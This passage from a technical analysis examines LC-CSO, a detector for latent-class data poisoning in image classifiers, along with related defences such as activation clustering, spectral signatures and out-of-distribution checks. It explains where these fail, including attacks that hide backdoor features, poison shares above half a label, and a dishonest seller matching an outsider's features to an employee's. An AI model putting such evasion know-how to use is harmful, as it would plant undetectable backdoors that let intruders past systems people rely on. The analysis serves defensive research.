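LC-CSO's lead of 0.29 over Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 is about three standard errors, even if the two results are treated as independent. Its lead of 0.17 over MM-BD on Tiny-ImageNet is only about 1.5. But both detectors examined the same models, so their AUCs are likely to rise and fall together. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains how to use this correlation to get a smaller standard error for the difference. With a correlation r between the two AUCs,

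SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂).

The lead on Tiny-ImageNet would be significant at the usual 5% level if r were at least about 0.4. Yang and colleagues don't report the scores needed to calculate r.

The formula for a single AUC also assumes that the attacked models are independent, which they aren't. Nine of the CIFAR-10 models have cat as their latent class. They were all trained on the same 50,000 images and differ mainly in the label given to the cats. If cats are easy to find, LC-CSO may do well on all nine.

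In the worst case, the nine models for each latent class would provide no more information than one, so there would in effect be ten attacked models instead of 90. The standard errors would then rise to 0.077 for CIFAR-10 and 0.108 for Tiny-ImageNet, and the lower ends of the intervals would fall to 0.74 and 0.56. LC-CSO would still beat guessing on both datasets, but only just on Tiny-ImageNet. The true values are probably somewhere between these figures and the earlier ones. All these calculations use the ordinary AUC, and the intervals would be different if the target rule were built in.

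### Centroids and the weight on entropy

The researchers also changed two parts of LC-CSO to see how much they matter. Comparing inputs with the centroid of each class gave an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10, while comparing them with each clean image gave 0.84. If the two results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.064, which is larger than the difference. Results from two versions of the same detector should be strongly correlated, which would lower the standard error, but the correlation would have to be at least about 0.87 for the improvement to be significant.

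The other test varied β, the weight of the entropy term.

| β | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The detector works fairly well with any of these values. The AUC rises steadily as the value increases to 0.0005, then falls back to 0.85 at the next value tested, the same as without the entropy term. The standard errors are large enough that the peak could be partly luck.

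Yang and colleagues say they chose the β that gave the lowest CSO penalty after the search, not the highest AUC, although 0.0005 gave both. This matters because a defender can measure the penalty without knowing which models are poisoned, whereas computing the AUC requires a set of models already known to be poisoned or clean.

But the explanation is puzzling, because with β at 0 the search only minimises the penalty, so that setting should produce the lowest penalty. Perhaps they counted only inputs that passed the confidence threshold, and a search without the entropy term might find fewer of those. They also don't say which models they used to choose β. If they averaged the penalty over all 100 CIFAR-10 models, 90 of which were attacked, the choice would have favoured a setting that makes attacked models look suspicious.

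This objection applies less to the Tiny-ImageNet result if β was chosen on CIFAR-10. That seems likely, because the 0.89 in the table matches the CIFAR-10 result.

### Unreported results and untested conditions

An ordinary AUC covers every value of the penalty threshold, but it still depends on the confidence threshold, which determines which inputs are counted. Yang and colleagues did not publish the value of either threshold. They also did not report how much the AUC changes when LC-CSO runs with different random starting points or a different set of 30 clean images per class.

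LC-CSO's results are averaged over 90 class pairs, with none reported for individual pairs. Research on label-only backdoors suggests that these could vary a lot. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tested a method that removes suspicious labels from CIFAR-10 before training. The method eliminated an attack from truck to deer but left about a quarter of the attack in place for three pairs of similar classes, including dog to cat. The direction of the attack also mattered. An attacker could relabel 265 images for dog to cat without the method flagging them, but only 82 for cat to dog. These numbers don't carry over to LC-CSO because the method works on the training data, but LC-CSO's average could hide differences just as large.

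All 180 attacked models were trained on the full set of poisoned images, so it is unknown whether LC-CSO would find a latent class of 500 images, or 50. The tests also used only one type of network and nine known classes per dataset. Yang and colleagues tested CSO for backdoors on 40 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, on traffic signs, and with several other networks, but they report no such tests for LC-CSO. A system with hundreds of employees would be much further from the tested conditions, because the search has to avoid every employee's features.

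LC-CSO has no reported results for faces, aircraft or malware, the uses that make the attack worrying. Malware might require a different search because LC-CSO adjusts an image in small steps, whereas many features of a computer program, such as whether it calls a certain function, can only be present or absent.

The researchers also did not test an attacker who knows how LC-CSO works. They did test such an attacker for backdoors, using a trigger that resembled the target class, dog. The trigger was a small piece of a dog's face, cut out at random and blended into each poisoned image. At the strongest blend, the similarity between the poisoned images and the target's intrinsic features was 0.64, almost as high as the 0.67 for genuine dog images. MM-BD with CSO still detected 90% of these attacks, and it detected 100% when the blend was at half strength or weaker.

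That result is encouraging, but LC-CSO relies on the latent class differing from every known class, not just from the target. An attacker could choose a latent class that shares most of its features with the known classes, or use only the photographs in which the outsider looks most like Ben. Either choice might make the attack succeed less often at the door.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication, the code for LC-CSO or a revised version of the paper.

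## Missed attacks and false alarms

LC-CSO assumes that a clean network has no input that gets a confident label but has features unlike those of any known class. Yang and colleagues hypothesize this but don't prove it. The detector can raise a false alarm if a clean network does have such an input, and it misses the attack if an attacked network has none.

False alarms matter a lot in practice because most models that people check will probably be clean. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models are poisoned, and a detector catches 80% of the poisoned models but also flags 10% of the clean ones. It raises 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct.

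There is no published false alarm rate for LC-CSO. For the backdoor detector, MM-BD with CSO, Yang and colleagues measured rates of 4% on CIFAR-10, 14% on images of 43 types of German traffic sign and 12% on 40 classes of Tiny-ImageNet.

### Confidence from long feature vectors

A clean network can be confident about a long feature vector with a low C, as the vector (1, 0, 10) showed in the small clean network with weights (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). For any vector (1, 0, b), that network's logits are still 4 and 0, while

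C = 1 / (2√(1 + b²)).

Raising b from 10 to 100 lowers C from 0.05 to 0.005, and the network is just as confident.

A vector's length can also magnify a meaningless weight. Training starts from random weights, so a clean head might keep a weight of 0.05 on the third feature for class 1. The vector (0, 0, 1) then has logits of 0.05 and 0, which give class 1 a probability of 0.51. The vector (0, 0, 80) has logits of 4 and 0, which give class 1 a probability of 0.98. Both vectors point in the same direction, so C is 0 for both.

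Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that something similar happens in almost any ReLU network, which is one whose layers replace negative numbers with zero. ResNets belong to this group. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input's entries plus a constant. If you multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α, you eventually enter a region that you never leave. The gap between the logits of classes j and k is then

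α(v_j − v_k) · x + (a_j − a_k),

where v_j and v_k are the two classes' weights in that region and a_j and a_k are the constants. Unless (v_j − v_k) · x is exactly zero, the gap grows without limit. As long as no two classes have identical weights in a region, the probability of one class approaches 100% for almost every x.

The same reasoning applies to the feature vector, although Hein and colleagues don't discuss cosine similarity. In the final region, the feature vector's direction converges as α grows, and so does C. If C converges to a low value, a large enough α will give the input both a low C and high confidence, even in a clean network.

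Real images can't grow like this because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But networks can also be confident about meaningless images within that range. Hein and colleagues started from images of smoothed noise and changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible. Even networks trained to be undecided about noise gave confident answers for some of the altered images, which had no structure resembling the training images.

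Hein and colleagues measured only the confidence, so this doesn't prove that LC-CSO would flag those networks. An image can look like noise to a person and still produce features that closely match those of frogs, in which case C would be high.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) raises a similar concern, reporting patches and more complex patterns that work as triggers in networks nobody had poisoned. Some of these natural triggers are features of the target class. Antlers, for example, make CIFAR-10 networks more likely to label an image as a deer, and LC-CSO would penalise antlers if the reference images of deer had them. A natural trigger unrelated to any known class would be more likely to cause a false alarm.

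A defender could guard against long vectors by comparing their lengths with those of the reference images' vectors. In the small network, the centroids have length 1 and (1, 0, 10) has a length of about 10. Suppose the search accepts only vectors of length 1 or less, and features can't be negative. For a probability of 0.9, the logit for class 1 must exceed the other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. With a weight of 4, the first feature must then be at least 0.55, so C can't be below 0.27. Yang and colleagues don't describe such a limit.

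### Honest variety within a class

Suppose Ben shaved off his beard last month. Many of his training photographs show the beard, but the 30 reference photographs, all taken this week, do not. LC-CSO might find an input with beard-like features that the network confidently labels as Ben. It would then report an attack, even though all the photographs and labels were genuine.

A better search couldn't prevent these errors, because an honest developer and an attacker can produce the same network. Suppose a training set gives cats and dogs the same label. This is an ordinary class with two kinds of member if the developer meant the label to be "pet", but a latent class attack if the developer meant "dog" and somebody else added the cats. The training program receives the same images and label numbers in both cases. If the reference set contains only dogs, LC-CSO will flag the honest model as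 often as the attacked one. A detector that catches 90% of these attacks must therefore also flag 90% of the honest models trained on the same data.

A defender who knows that the label means "pet" can avoid the false alarm by putting cats in the reference set. With less obvious kinds, he may not know that anything is missing. If a kind makes up a share s of a class, and he picks 30 images at random, the chance of missing it altogether is

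(1 − s)³⁰.

If a defender has 30 randomly chosen images of a class, the chance that they include none of a particular kind of image is 21% when that kind makes up 5% of the class and 74% when it makes up 1%. If each of nine classes has one kind with a 5% share, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the nine kinds is missing. The defender would need about 300 images of a class to have a 95% chance of including a kind with a 1% share.

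Including a single image of a rare kind of class member among the reference images wouldn't help much. Suppose ordinary members of the class have the features (1, 0), the rare kind has (0, 1), and the mask keeps both features. If one of the 30 reference images shows the rare kind, the centroid is (29/30, 1/30), and its cosine similarity to the rare kind is only 0.03. With five such images the similarity is 0.20, and with 15 it is 0.71. Choosing roughly equal numbers of each kind should therefore work better than choosing at random.

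In backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, CSO's false alarm rate fell from 30% with one reference image per class to zero with 100. Yang and colleagues also blurred the reference images or shifted their colours, and this hardly affected how well CSO detected attacks. They give no false alarm rates for the altered images, and blurring every image doesn't show what happens when a whole kind of image is missing from the reference set.

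Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue more generally that a backdoor can resemble a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify images of other classes as cats when they added a hat. An honestly collected dataset could also happen to contain many cats in hats. They found a trigger in unmodified training data too, since adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet network label it as a tennis ball.

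Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. LC-CSO in effect assumes that the reference images represent everything that legitimately belongs to each class. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training data includes one more such example. Their assumption probably wouldn't separate legitimate variety from a latent class either, since one of their examples of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog.

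Interpreting the alarm therefore requires knowing what the labels were meant to cover. If LC-CSO's picture seems to show a beard, the company can ask Ben for an old photograph, add similar photographs to the reference set and run the search again. A buyer who can get this information only from the seller has to trust the seller's account.

### When the trace is too faint

An attack is hard to detect if the latent class has nearly the same features as the target. The linear argument for CSO gives a rough idea of how similar they have to be. Suppose the target's features are (1, 0, 0) and the latent class's are (s, 0, √(1 − s²)), so that s is their cosine similarity. If training adds four times each vector to the weights for class 1, they become

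w₁ = (4 + 4s, 0, 4√(1 − s²)).

When s = 0, this is (4, 0, 4), as in the earlier attacked network. The weights for class 2 are still (0, 4, 0). The table shows how confident the network is about the third feature alone, and the lowest C at which any vector of length 1 without negative entries reaches a probability of 0.9.

| Similarity of latent and target class | Probability of class 1 at (0, 0, 1) | Lowest C with a probability of 0.9 |
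|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

A clean network with weights of (8, 0, 0) also gives the result in the last row. Its lowest C is 0.14 instead of 0.27 because larger weights produce high confidence with less of the first feature.

In this example, a similarity of 0.8 doesn't hide the attack at all. At 0.98, the attacked and clean networks still differ by 0.05, but ordinary variation between real networks could easily exceed that difference. Real latent and target classes might be this similar, since the groups in experiments on merged labels ranged from clearly separate to almost completely mixed.

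Limiting the length of the feature vectors would make such an attack harder to find. At a similarity of 0.98, the vector (0, 0, 3) has a probability of 0.92 and a C of 0, so a search without a limit would detect the attack. The clean network with a leftover weight of 0.05 reaches a probability of 0.9 only at a length of about 44. A limit of 10 would therefore separate these two networks, but a limit of 1 would miss the attack, and searching without one would risk a false alarm. Nobody has reported what lengths occur in real attacked and clean networks.

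Similarity to a known class other than the target may have the opposite effect. Suppose the latent class has the features (0, 0.8, 0.6), so it resembles class 2, but the attacker labels it as class 1. Its logit for class 2 is 4 × 0.8, or 3.2. To put class 1 ahead by 4, the head could use a weight of 12 on the third feature, since 12 × 0.6 = 7.2. The vector (0, 0, 1) would then have logits of 12 and 0, a clearer trace than in the first row of the table. Cats share many features with dogs, so labelling cats as ships might be easier to detect than labelling them as dogs.

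The effect of a small dose is less clear. Yang and colleagues make their linear argument for classifiers that include the support vector machine. In its strict form, this classifier finds the smallest weights that put every training example on the right side of the decision boundary by a fixed margin, so repeating an example changes nothing. A latent class with one image would therefore leave as strong a trace as one with 5,000 copies of that image.

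Deep networks also have to learn the features, and a few varied photographs may not be enough for a network to learn a feature they share. Backdoors were easier to detect at higher poisoning rates, and the same may be true of latent classes.

### Attackers who try to hide the difference

An attacker who knows that a detector relies on separate features can try to make them less separate. Yang and colleagues tested MM-BD, with and without CSO, against several backdoor attacks that do this. The table gives the share of trials in which the detector found the attack and its target.

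| Backdoor attack | What the attacker controls | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Blend | Training data | Not reported | 98% |
| Adaptive-Blend-2 | Training data | Not reported | 90–100% |
| Narcissus | Training data | 16% | 56% |
| DRUPE | Training of a network that others build on | 4% | 60% |
| Bypass | Training of the finished classifier | 0% | 40% |

The trigger for Adaptive-Blend-2 came from a picture of a dog's face. Both versions of Adaptive-Blend use altered training images to make the backdoor's features harder to separate from ordinary ones, but CSO still detected nearly all of these attacks. DRUPE and Bypass instead make the network represent poisoned and clean inputs similarly. CSO helped considerably against both, but it missed 40% of the DRUPE attacks and 60% of the Bypass attacks.

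An attack can be hard to detect even when the attacker doesn't control training. Narcissus only alters training images and leaves their labels correct, but it changes how the network represents those images, and CSO missed 44% of the Narcissus attacks.

Yang and colleagues did not test any of these methods with a latent class. Someone who can only add ordinary photographs of the outsider has little influence over how the network represents them, but a dishonest seller could try to make the outsider's features match Ben's. If he succeeded completely, LC-CSO would have no separate direction to find.

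### What the mathematical proofs cover

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learning methods can't resist false labels. They assume two labels, k groups that don't overlap, and a learner that knows which group each example belongs to. Like the idealised learner that Gupta and colleagues analysed, this learner gives each group the most common label among that group's examples, regardless of the labels in other groups.

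According to the theorem, for any dataset of n examples, adding at most n/k examples can make every such learner return its original answers with probability below one half. In the proof, the attacker picks the smallest group, which has at most n/k examples, and adds a copy of each of its examples with the opposite label. The learner then has equal evidence for both labels. Strictly speaking, this is a tie, so the attacker might need one more example to be sure of changing the answer.

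The attack can use fewer false labels if some groups are rare. With 1,000 examples in five groups, the general result allows up to 200 false labels, but 20 will very probably be enough if the rarest group is expected to make up 1% of the data.

This result is about resisting an attack during training, so it doesn't rule out finding the attack in the finished network. Its assumptions also don't fit a latent class very well. The clean data contains no examples of the outsider, and neither "Ana" nor "Chloe" would be a correct label for him. Neural networks also don't always treat groups separately. Jagielski and colleagues note that even with twice as many false labels as true ones, none of the groups they attacked fell to 0% accuracy. They also limit the theorem to defences without human input and suggest that a carefully annotated validation set might reveal an attack. LC-CSO's reference set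 is a human input, but it has no examples of the class the defender wants to find.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can deliver a backdoored model that no efficient program can distinguish from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe. With a secret key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that the model misclassifies it.

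One version of the backdoor works for any classifier, but it is hidden only from people who can run inputs through the model and can't read its weights. Another version stays hidden even from people who can read the weights, but only in certain models that use random features. Activating this second backdoor requires changing an input of d numbers by about d^ε, where ε is small. Fooling a model without a backdoor requires a change of about √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so √d is about 55, while d^ε with ε = 0.1 is about 2.2, ignoring constant factors.

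Neither version proves that a latent class is undetectable. LC-CSO uses the network's inner features, and the ResNets it was tested on learned those features from data. The latent class attacker also has no key and usually doesn't control the training. But a dishonest seller could choose a hidden backdoor instead of a latent class, so a model that passes LC-CSO isn't necessarily safe.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about triggers. Its proof compares a dataset known to be clean with a suspect one. It uses each dataset to calculate how well every possible label fits a given input, then lists the labels whose p-value is above a threshold ε. If the datasets are independent and the order of their examples doesn't matter, both lists contain the correct label with probability at least (1 − ε)². With ε = 0.05, this is 90.25%,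 so the two lists should have no label in common less than 10% of the time.

By the paper's definition, a successful trigger produces two lists of labels with none in common, because the poisoned data leaves only the attacker's label and the clean data rules that label out. Finding no shared label is therefore evidence of an attack.

The proof doesn't cover a latent class. It concerns attacks that alter examples already in the dataset, and the paper acknowledges that attacks that add examples fall outside its definition. Success also requires the clean data to favour the input's true label over the attacker's, but the outsider has no true label among the known classes. The test also needs a clean training set and an input that triggers the attack, and a post-training defender has neither. A defender with both could train a clean model and compare how the two models label a photograph of the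 outsider.

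## Detection with the training data or with live inputs

LC-CSO searches for the outsider without any photographs of him. A developer who still has the training files has hundreds of photographs of him, mixed in with Ben's, and the company that runs the camera gets a new one each time he comes to the door.

### Splitting each label in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find poisoned training examples from their feature vectors. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, and keeps the vectors from the last hidden layer. For each label, a program reduces each vector to ten numbers and divides the vectors into two clusters with k-means.

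K-means returns two clusters even for a clean label, so the developer needs a way to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Size.** Labels with 15% poison split about 85 to 15, while clean ones split more evenly, 70 to 30 at most.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score is high when examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned labels and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.
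- **Reclassification.** The developer trains a second network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the examples he left out. If more of them go to some other class than to their own label, the cluster is probably poison.

Reclassification worked best. When a tenth of the examples under each MNIST label were digits with a trigger, the clustering itself assigned 99.97% of the examples to the correct cluster, compared with 58.6% when it used raw pixels.

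The separation test is less reliable for other triggers. Guo and colleagues note in their survey that features of clean and poisoned images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found many clean sets with higher silhouette scores than sets that contained backdoor images.

A latent class that supplies half of a label's examples causes problems for all three tests. The examples split into two clusters of equal size, as they do for a clean label. The silhouette score may still be high, but the developer is then supposed to treat the smaller cluster as the poison, which is impossible when the clusters are the same size.

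The result of reclassification depends on the pair of classes. By the earlier rough estimates, a network trained without cats labels about 45% of them as dogs, 18% as birds and 1% as automobiles. If the attacker labelled the cats as dogs, "dog" is still their most common label after retraining, so the cluster passes the test. If the attacker labelled them as automobiles, "dog" is more common than "automobile", so the test flags them. But if the developer leaves out the real automobiles instead, the second network is trained only on cats for the automobile label. It will probably classify the real automobiles as trucks, so the test flags those too.

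With a few trusted photographs, the developer could tell which cluster is genuine by checking which one they fall into. He can also inspect the clusters by eye. Chen and colleagues suggest showing each cluster as a mosaic of small pictures, which would make it easy to notice that a folder contains two different men.

All of this assumes that the latent class forms its own cluster. In one test, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s that carried a trigger. The method still sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly. But the network had also seen many 4s, 5s and 6s under their own labels, so it had to learn to recognize them. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from each other, probably because nothing in training required the network to distinguish them. A latent class, like the 8s, has no label of its own. The earlier experiments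 with merged labels suggest that it would still separate from a very different target class, as cats would from ships, but perhaps not from a similar one.

### Scoring outliers

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every training example an outlier score. For each label, they subtract the average feature vector R̄ from each example's vector R(x), then find the direction v in which the results vary most. The score is

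((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

They remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples they expect, and retrain from scratch. On CIFAR-10, 250 images with a trigger were enough to plant a backdoor. After removal and retraining, the network misclassified images with the trigger at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's. Recent papers still use the method, including *SCRUB-FL* (2026) and, for models that process program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

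The score works because a small group shifts the average only slightly towards itself and so stays far from the average. Suppose the latent and genuine images form two tight clusters a distance d apart, and the latent images make up a fraction p of the images with that label. The average then lies between the clusters, (1 − p)d from the latent images and pd from the genuine ones. The scores are the squares of these distances.

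| Latent share of the label | Score of latent images | Score of genuine images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90d² | 0.0025d² |
| 25% | 0.56d² | 0.06d² |
| 50% | 0.25d² | 0.25d² |
| 60% | 0.16d² | 0.36d² |

When 50% of the images with a given label are poisoned, the poisoned and genuine images get the same scores, and the method does no better than chance. With 5,000 cats among 10,000 images labelled "dog", it would remove 7,500 images and leave about 1,250 cats and 1,250 dogs, so half of the remaining images would still be mislabelled. Above 50%, the genuine images look like the outliers.

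Very small doses are also difficult to detect. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share (below one half) and σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. This guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart for a share of 5%, and about 24σ apart for 1%, though the method may also work at smaller distances.

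### Results on harder attacks

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski and colleagues tried both methods on attacks without a trigger. For each dataset, they chose the group of inputs that the attack had damaged most. The last column gives the target damage in percentage points.

| Data | Method | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
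| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 → 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 → 29.0 |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 → 47.7 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 → 51.7 |

Activation clustering found every poisoned face but removed a quarter of the training data, and Jagielski and colleagues attribute the small improvement to this loss. On the film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the data and about 15% of the poison, which is no better than random removal. Poison made up only a small part of the data with each label, so these failures have a different cause from the 50% problem.

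They also tested TRIM, which repeatedly removes the examples with the highest loss and retrains. It reduced the damage to one group of faces from 48 points to −2, but increased the damage to another from 24 to 26. In a small artificial example, the poison outnumbered the genuine members of a group, so TRIM discarded the genuine ones. TRIM would probably miss a latent class that the network has learned well, because the network fits the false labels in that class as easily as true ones, so their loss is low.

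In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested a case where poison made up most of a label. They used one-second recordings of spoken commands such as "left" and "stop". They added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings of miscellaneous words and labelled them "left". Only 3,577 recordings contained that word, so about 60% of the recordings labelled "left" were poison.

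The attack succeeded 99.75% of the time. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poison and 24% of the genuine recordings, while spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the genuine recordings. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time after either method was applied. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the proportion of poison was too high for these methods to work, and that a quiet sound spread over a recording may also be harder to find than a patch on an image.

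Their own method first learns features without using the labels. It trains a network called DINO to give similar vectors to different versions of the same recording, then sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters. In each cluster, it keeps the recordings with the most common label and discards the others. It then uses the remaining labels to find features that separate the classes better, and clusters everything again. This removed 99.72% of the poisoned recordings and 5.50% of the genuine ones, and reduced the attack success rate to 0.25%.

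The method works when the clap is at 10% volume because a miscellaneous word with a quiet clap still sounds like other miscellaneous words, most of which have the right label. When the clap was at 50% volume, the method removed only 0.02% of the poison. The words with loud claps probably formed their own clusters, in which "left" was the most common label.

Photographs of the outsider would do the same. They are all labelled "Ben", so a cluster containing only the outsider has a single label and the method keeps it. The method might detect a latent class that resembles a known class other than the target. For example, cats labelled as ships could fall into clusters of dogs, where "dog" would be the majority label.

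### When a cluster is a foreign class

A cluster may be a legitimate part of its class. Photographs of Ben could split by whether he has a beard, or by whether they were taken indoors or outdoors. Yang and colleagues point out that a cluster alone doesn't show that its members form a separate class or that anyone mislabelled them.

They suggest combining clustering with CSO. The developer would calculate the penalty C for each real image in a cluster, instead of searching for an artificial image, and combine the results into one score. In the earlier door camera example with four features, suppose the centroids are (10, 0, 0, 0) for Ana, (0, 10, 0, 0) for Ben and (0, 0, 10, 0) for Chloe. An ordinary photograph of Ben has a C of about 0.33. If photographs of him with a beard have the features (0, 8, 0, 6), their C is about 0.27. The outsider, at (0, 0, 0, 10), has a C of 0.

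This would avoid LC-CSO's problem with images that no camera could produce. It could still fail if the network represents the outsider and Ben the same way, or if the beard changes Ben's features so much that he looks like an outsider too. Yang and colleagues haven't tested the combination.

Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, address honest mislabelling. Their paper is an early version of the 2024 work by Zhao and colleagues that the latent class paper cites. In their example, a clinic without a CT scanner records every case of lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia, and the recorded symptoms don't distinguish the disease well enough to reveal it. They also mention a new type of aircraft that observers record as an older type.

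Their method first trains a model that can decline to answer when its confidence is low. If it declines too often, the developer suspects a hidden class and pays for extra measurements, such as CT scans, on some of the examples. The program identifies the measurement that helps most and trains a second model that uses it. The first model classifies the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to the second, which may classify them as unknown.

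Zhang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits described by six sets of measurements, with some digits given the labels of others. When the method started with the least informative set and could acquire up to 30% of the possible extra measurements, it raised accuracy from 57.5% to 87.0%. When it started with the most informative set, it didn't improve accuracy, which was 93.4% before and 92.5% after.

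The method assumes that confident predictions are safe, an assumption that a latent class attack is likely to violate. In some of the experiments, members of the hidden class were randomly given one of two labels, which would tend to make a model's predictions uncertain. The outsider's photographs, however, are all labelled "Ben", and a camera's images contain enough information to recognise him, so the model is likely to predict "Ben" with confidence.

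Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, look instead for errors the model makes with high confidence. They group examples by similarity and by the model's confidence, then ask someone who knows the right answers to check a few, concentrating on groups where errors turn up. This suits photographs of staff, because a colleague can see at a glance that a man isn't Ben. It could also help when only a small share of the examples are poisoned. A random check of ten images would usually miss 50 cats among 5,000 dogs, but if the cats form their own group, checking one image from that group would reveal the problem.

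### Checking people at the door

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection decides whether an input differs from the data a model was trained on. A simple version uses the highest softmax probability and rejects the input if

max p_k(x) < τ,

where τ is a threshold such as 0.85. A stranger's face might give 50% for Ben, 30% for Ana and 20% for Chloe, and the camera would keep the door shut.

The network was trained to give the outsider's photographs a probability close to 100% for Ben, so this check will probably let him in while stopping other strangers. In the 2017 face recognition experiment, a threshold of 0.85 didn't stop the attacker's noisy photographs either.

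A check on the feature vectors might do better, but only if it uses trusted photographs. If the network represents Ben as (0, 10, 0, 0) and the outsider as (0, 0, 0, 10), the outsider's cosine similarity to the average of Ben's clean photographs is 0. If the average comes from the poisoned folder, where half the photographs show the outsider, it is (0, 5, 0, 5). Both men then have a similarity of 0.71 to it, so the check can't distinguish them.

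A company could check the camera's identifications with a separate face verification network trained only on trusted data, which would not contain the false labels. This network would compare each visitor with clean photographs of the person the camera identified. In the master key experiment, the unpoisoned face verification network rarely accepted the attacker's photographs. Thirty photographs per employee are too few to train a good face network from scratch, so the company would have to get one from another supplier and trust that supplier.

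This second check is weakest when the poisoned network mistakes an input for a similar class. By the same rough estimates as before, a system that rejects any input on which the poisoned and trusted networks disagree would catch about 55% of the cats that a poisoned network classifies as dogs, and 99% of those it classifies as automobiles.

Yang and colleagues discuss OOD detection but don't test it on their attack. Unlike LC-CSO, it can't be used to warn a buyer before the outsider arrives, only to reject him when he does.

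### Repairing the model

A developer who finds the poisoned images can delete them and retrain. If he finds them all, he gets the model he would have had without the attack. That model still has no label for the outsider, so it may sometimes mistake the outsider for Ben.

Removing only part of the poisoned data may not stop an attack. Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen of the original 5,407 poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate again. Their attack used a trigger, which is probably easier for a model to learn than a varied class, so a latent class attack might need more poisoned examples.

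Retraining from scratch is also slow. Chen and colleagues instead gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training. This took 14 epochs on the relabelled examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 on the full dataset. Error rates fell from 31–35% to below 2%.

A latent class has no correct label among the known classes, but the developer can add one. If the door camera gets a fourth output, "not staff", and the outsider's photographs move to it, the data contradicts the old label for the first time. On CIFAR-10, the result would be an ordinary ten-class model. The earlier figures for how often clean models confuse cats with other classes give a rough comparison:

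| Model | Cats labelled as dogs, if that was the target | Cats labelled as automobiles, if that was the target |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 93% | 93% |
| Retrained without the cats | about 45% | about 1% |
| Retrained with a label for cats | about 8% | about 0.2% |

The 93% is the average for all pairs, and the other figures come from a different network, so only the large differences are informative. They suggest that a new label is most useful when the latent class resembles the target. A new label may not help against a second outsider. *Exploratory Learning* (2013) applies a similar idea to partly labelled data and lets the program create new classes as it learns.

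A buyer without the training data could fine-tune the model on clean photographs of the staff, but these contain nothing that contradicts the outsider's false label. If the head recognises him by a fourth feature that is always 0 for the staff, their photographs produce no error signal for that feature's weight, so ordinary fine-tuning of the head leaves that weight unchanged.

Pruning might remove the backdoor. Chen and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg that switches off neurons that are inactive on clean data, then fine-tunes the network, with some loss of accuracy. A feature that only the outsider activates would be an obvious candidate for pruning. But if the network recognises him by the same features as Ben, pruning them would also stop it from recognising Ben.

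Yang and colleagues tested none of these repairs. A buyer who can't obtain the data may do better to reject the model. If LC-CSO's picture is clear enough to identify the latent class, though, the buyer could collect photographs of that class and fine-tune the model with a new label for it.
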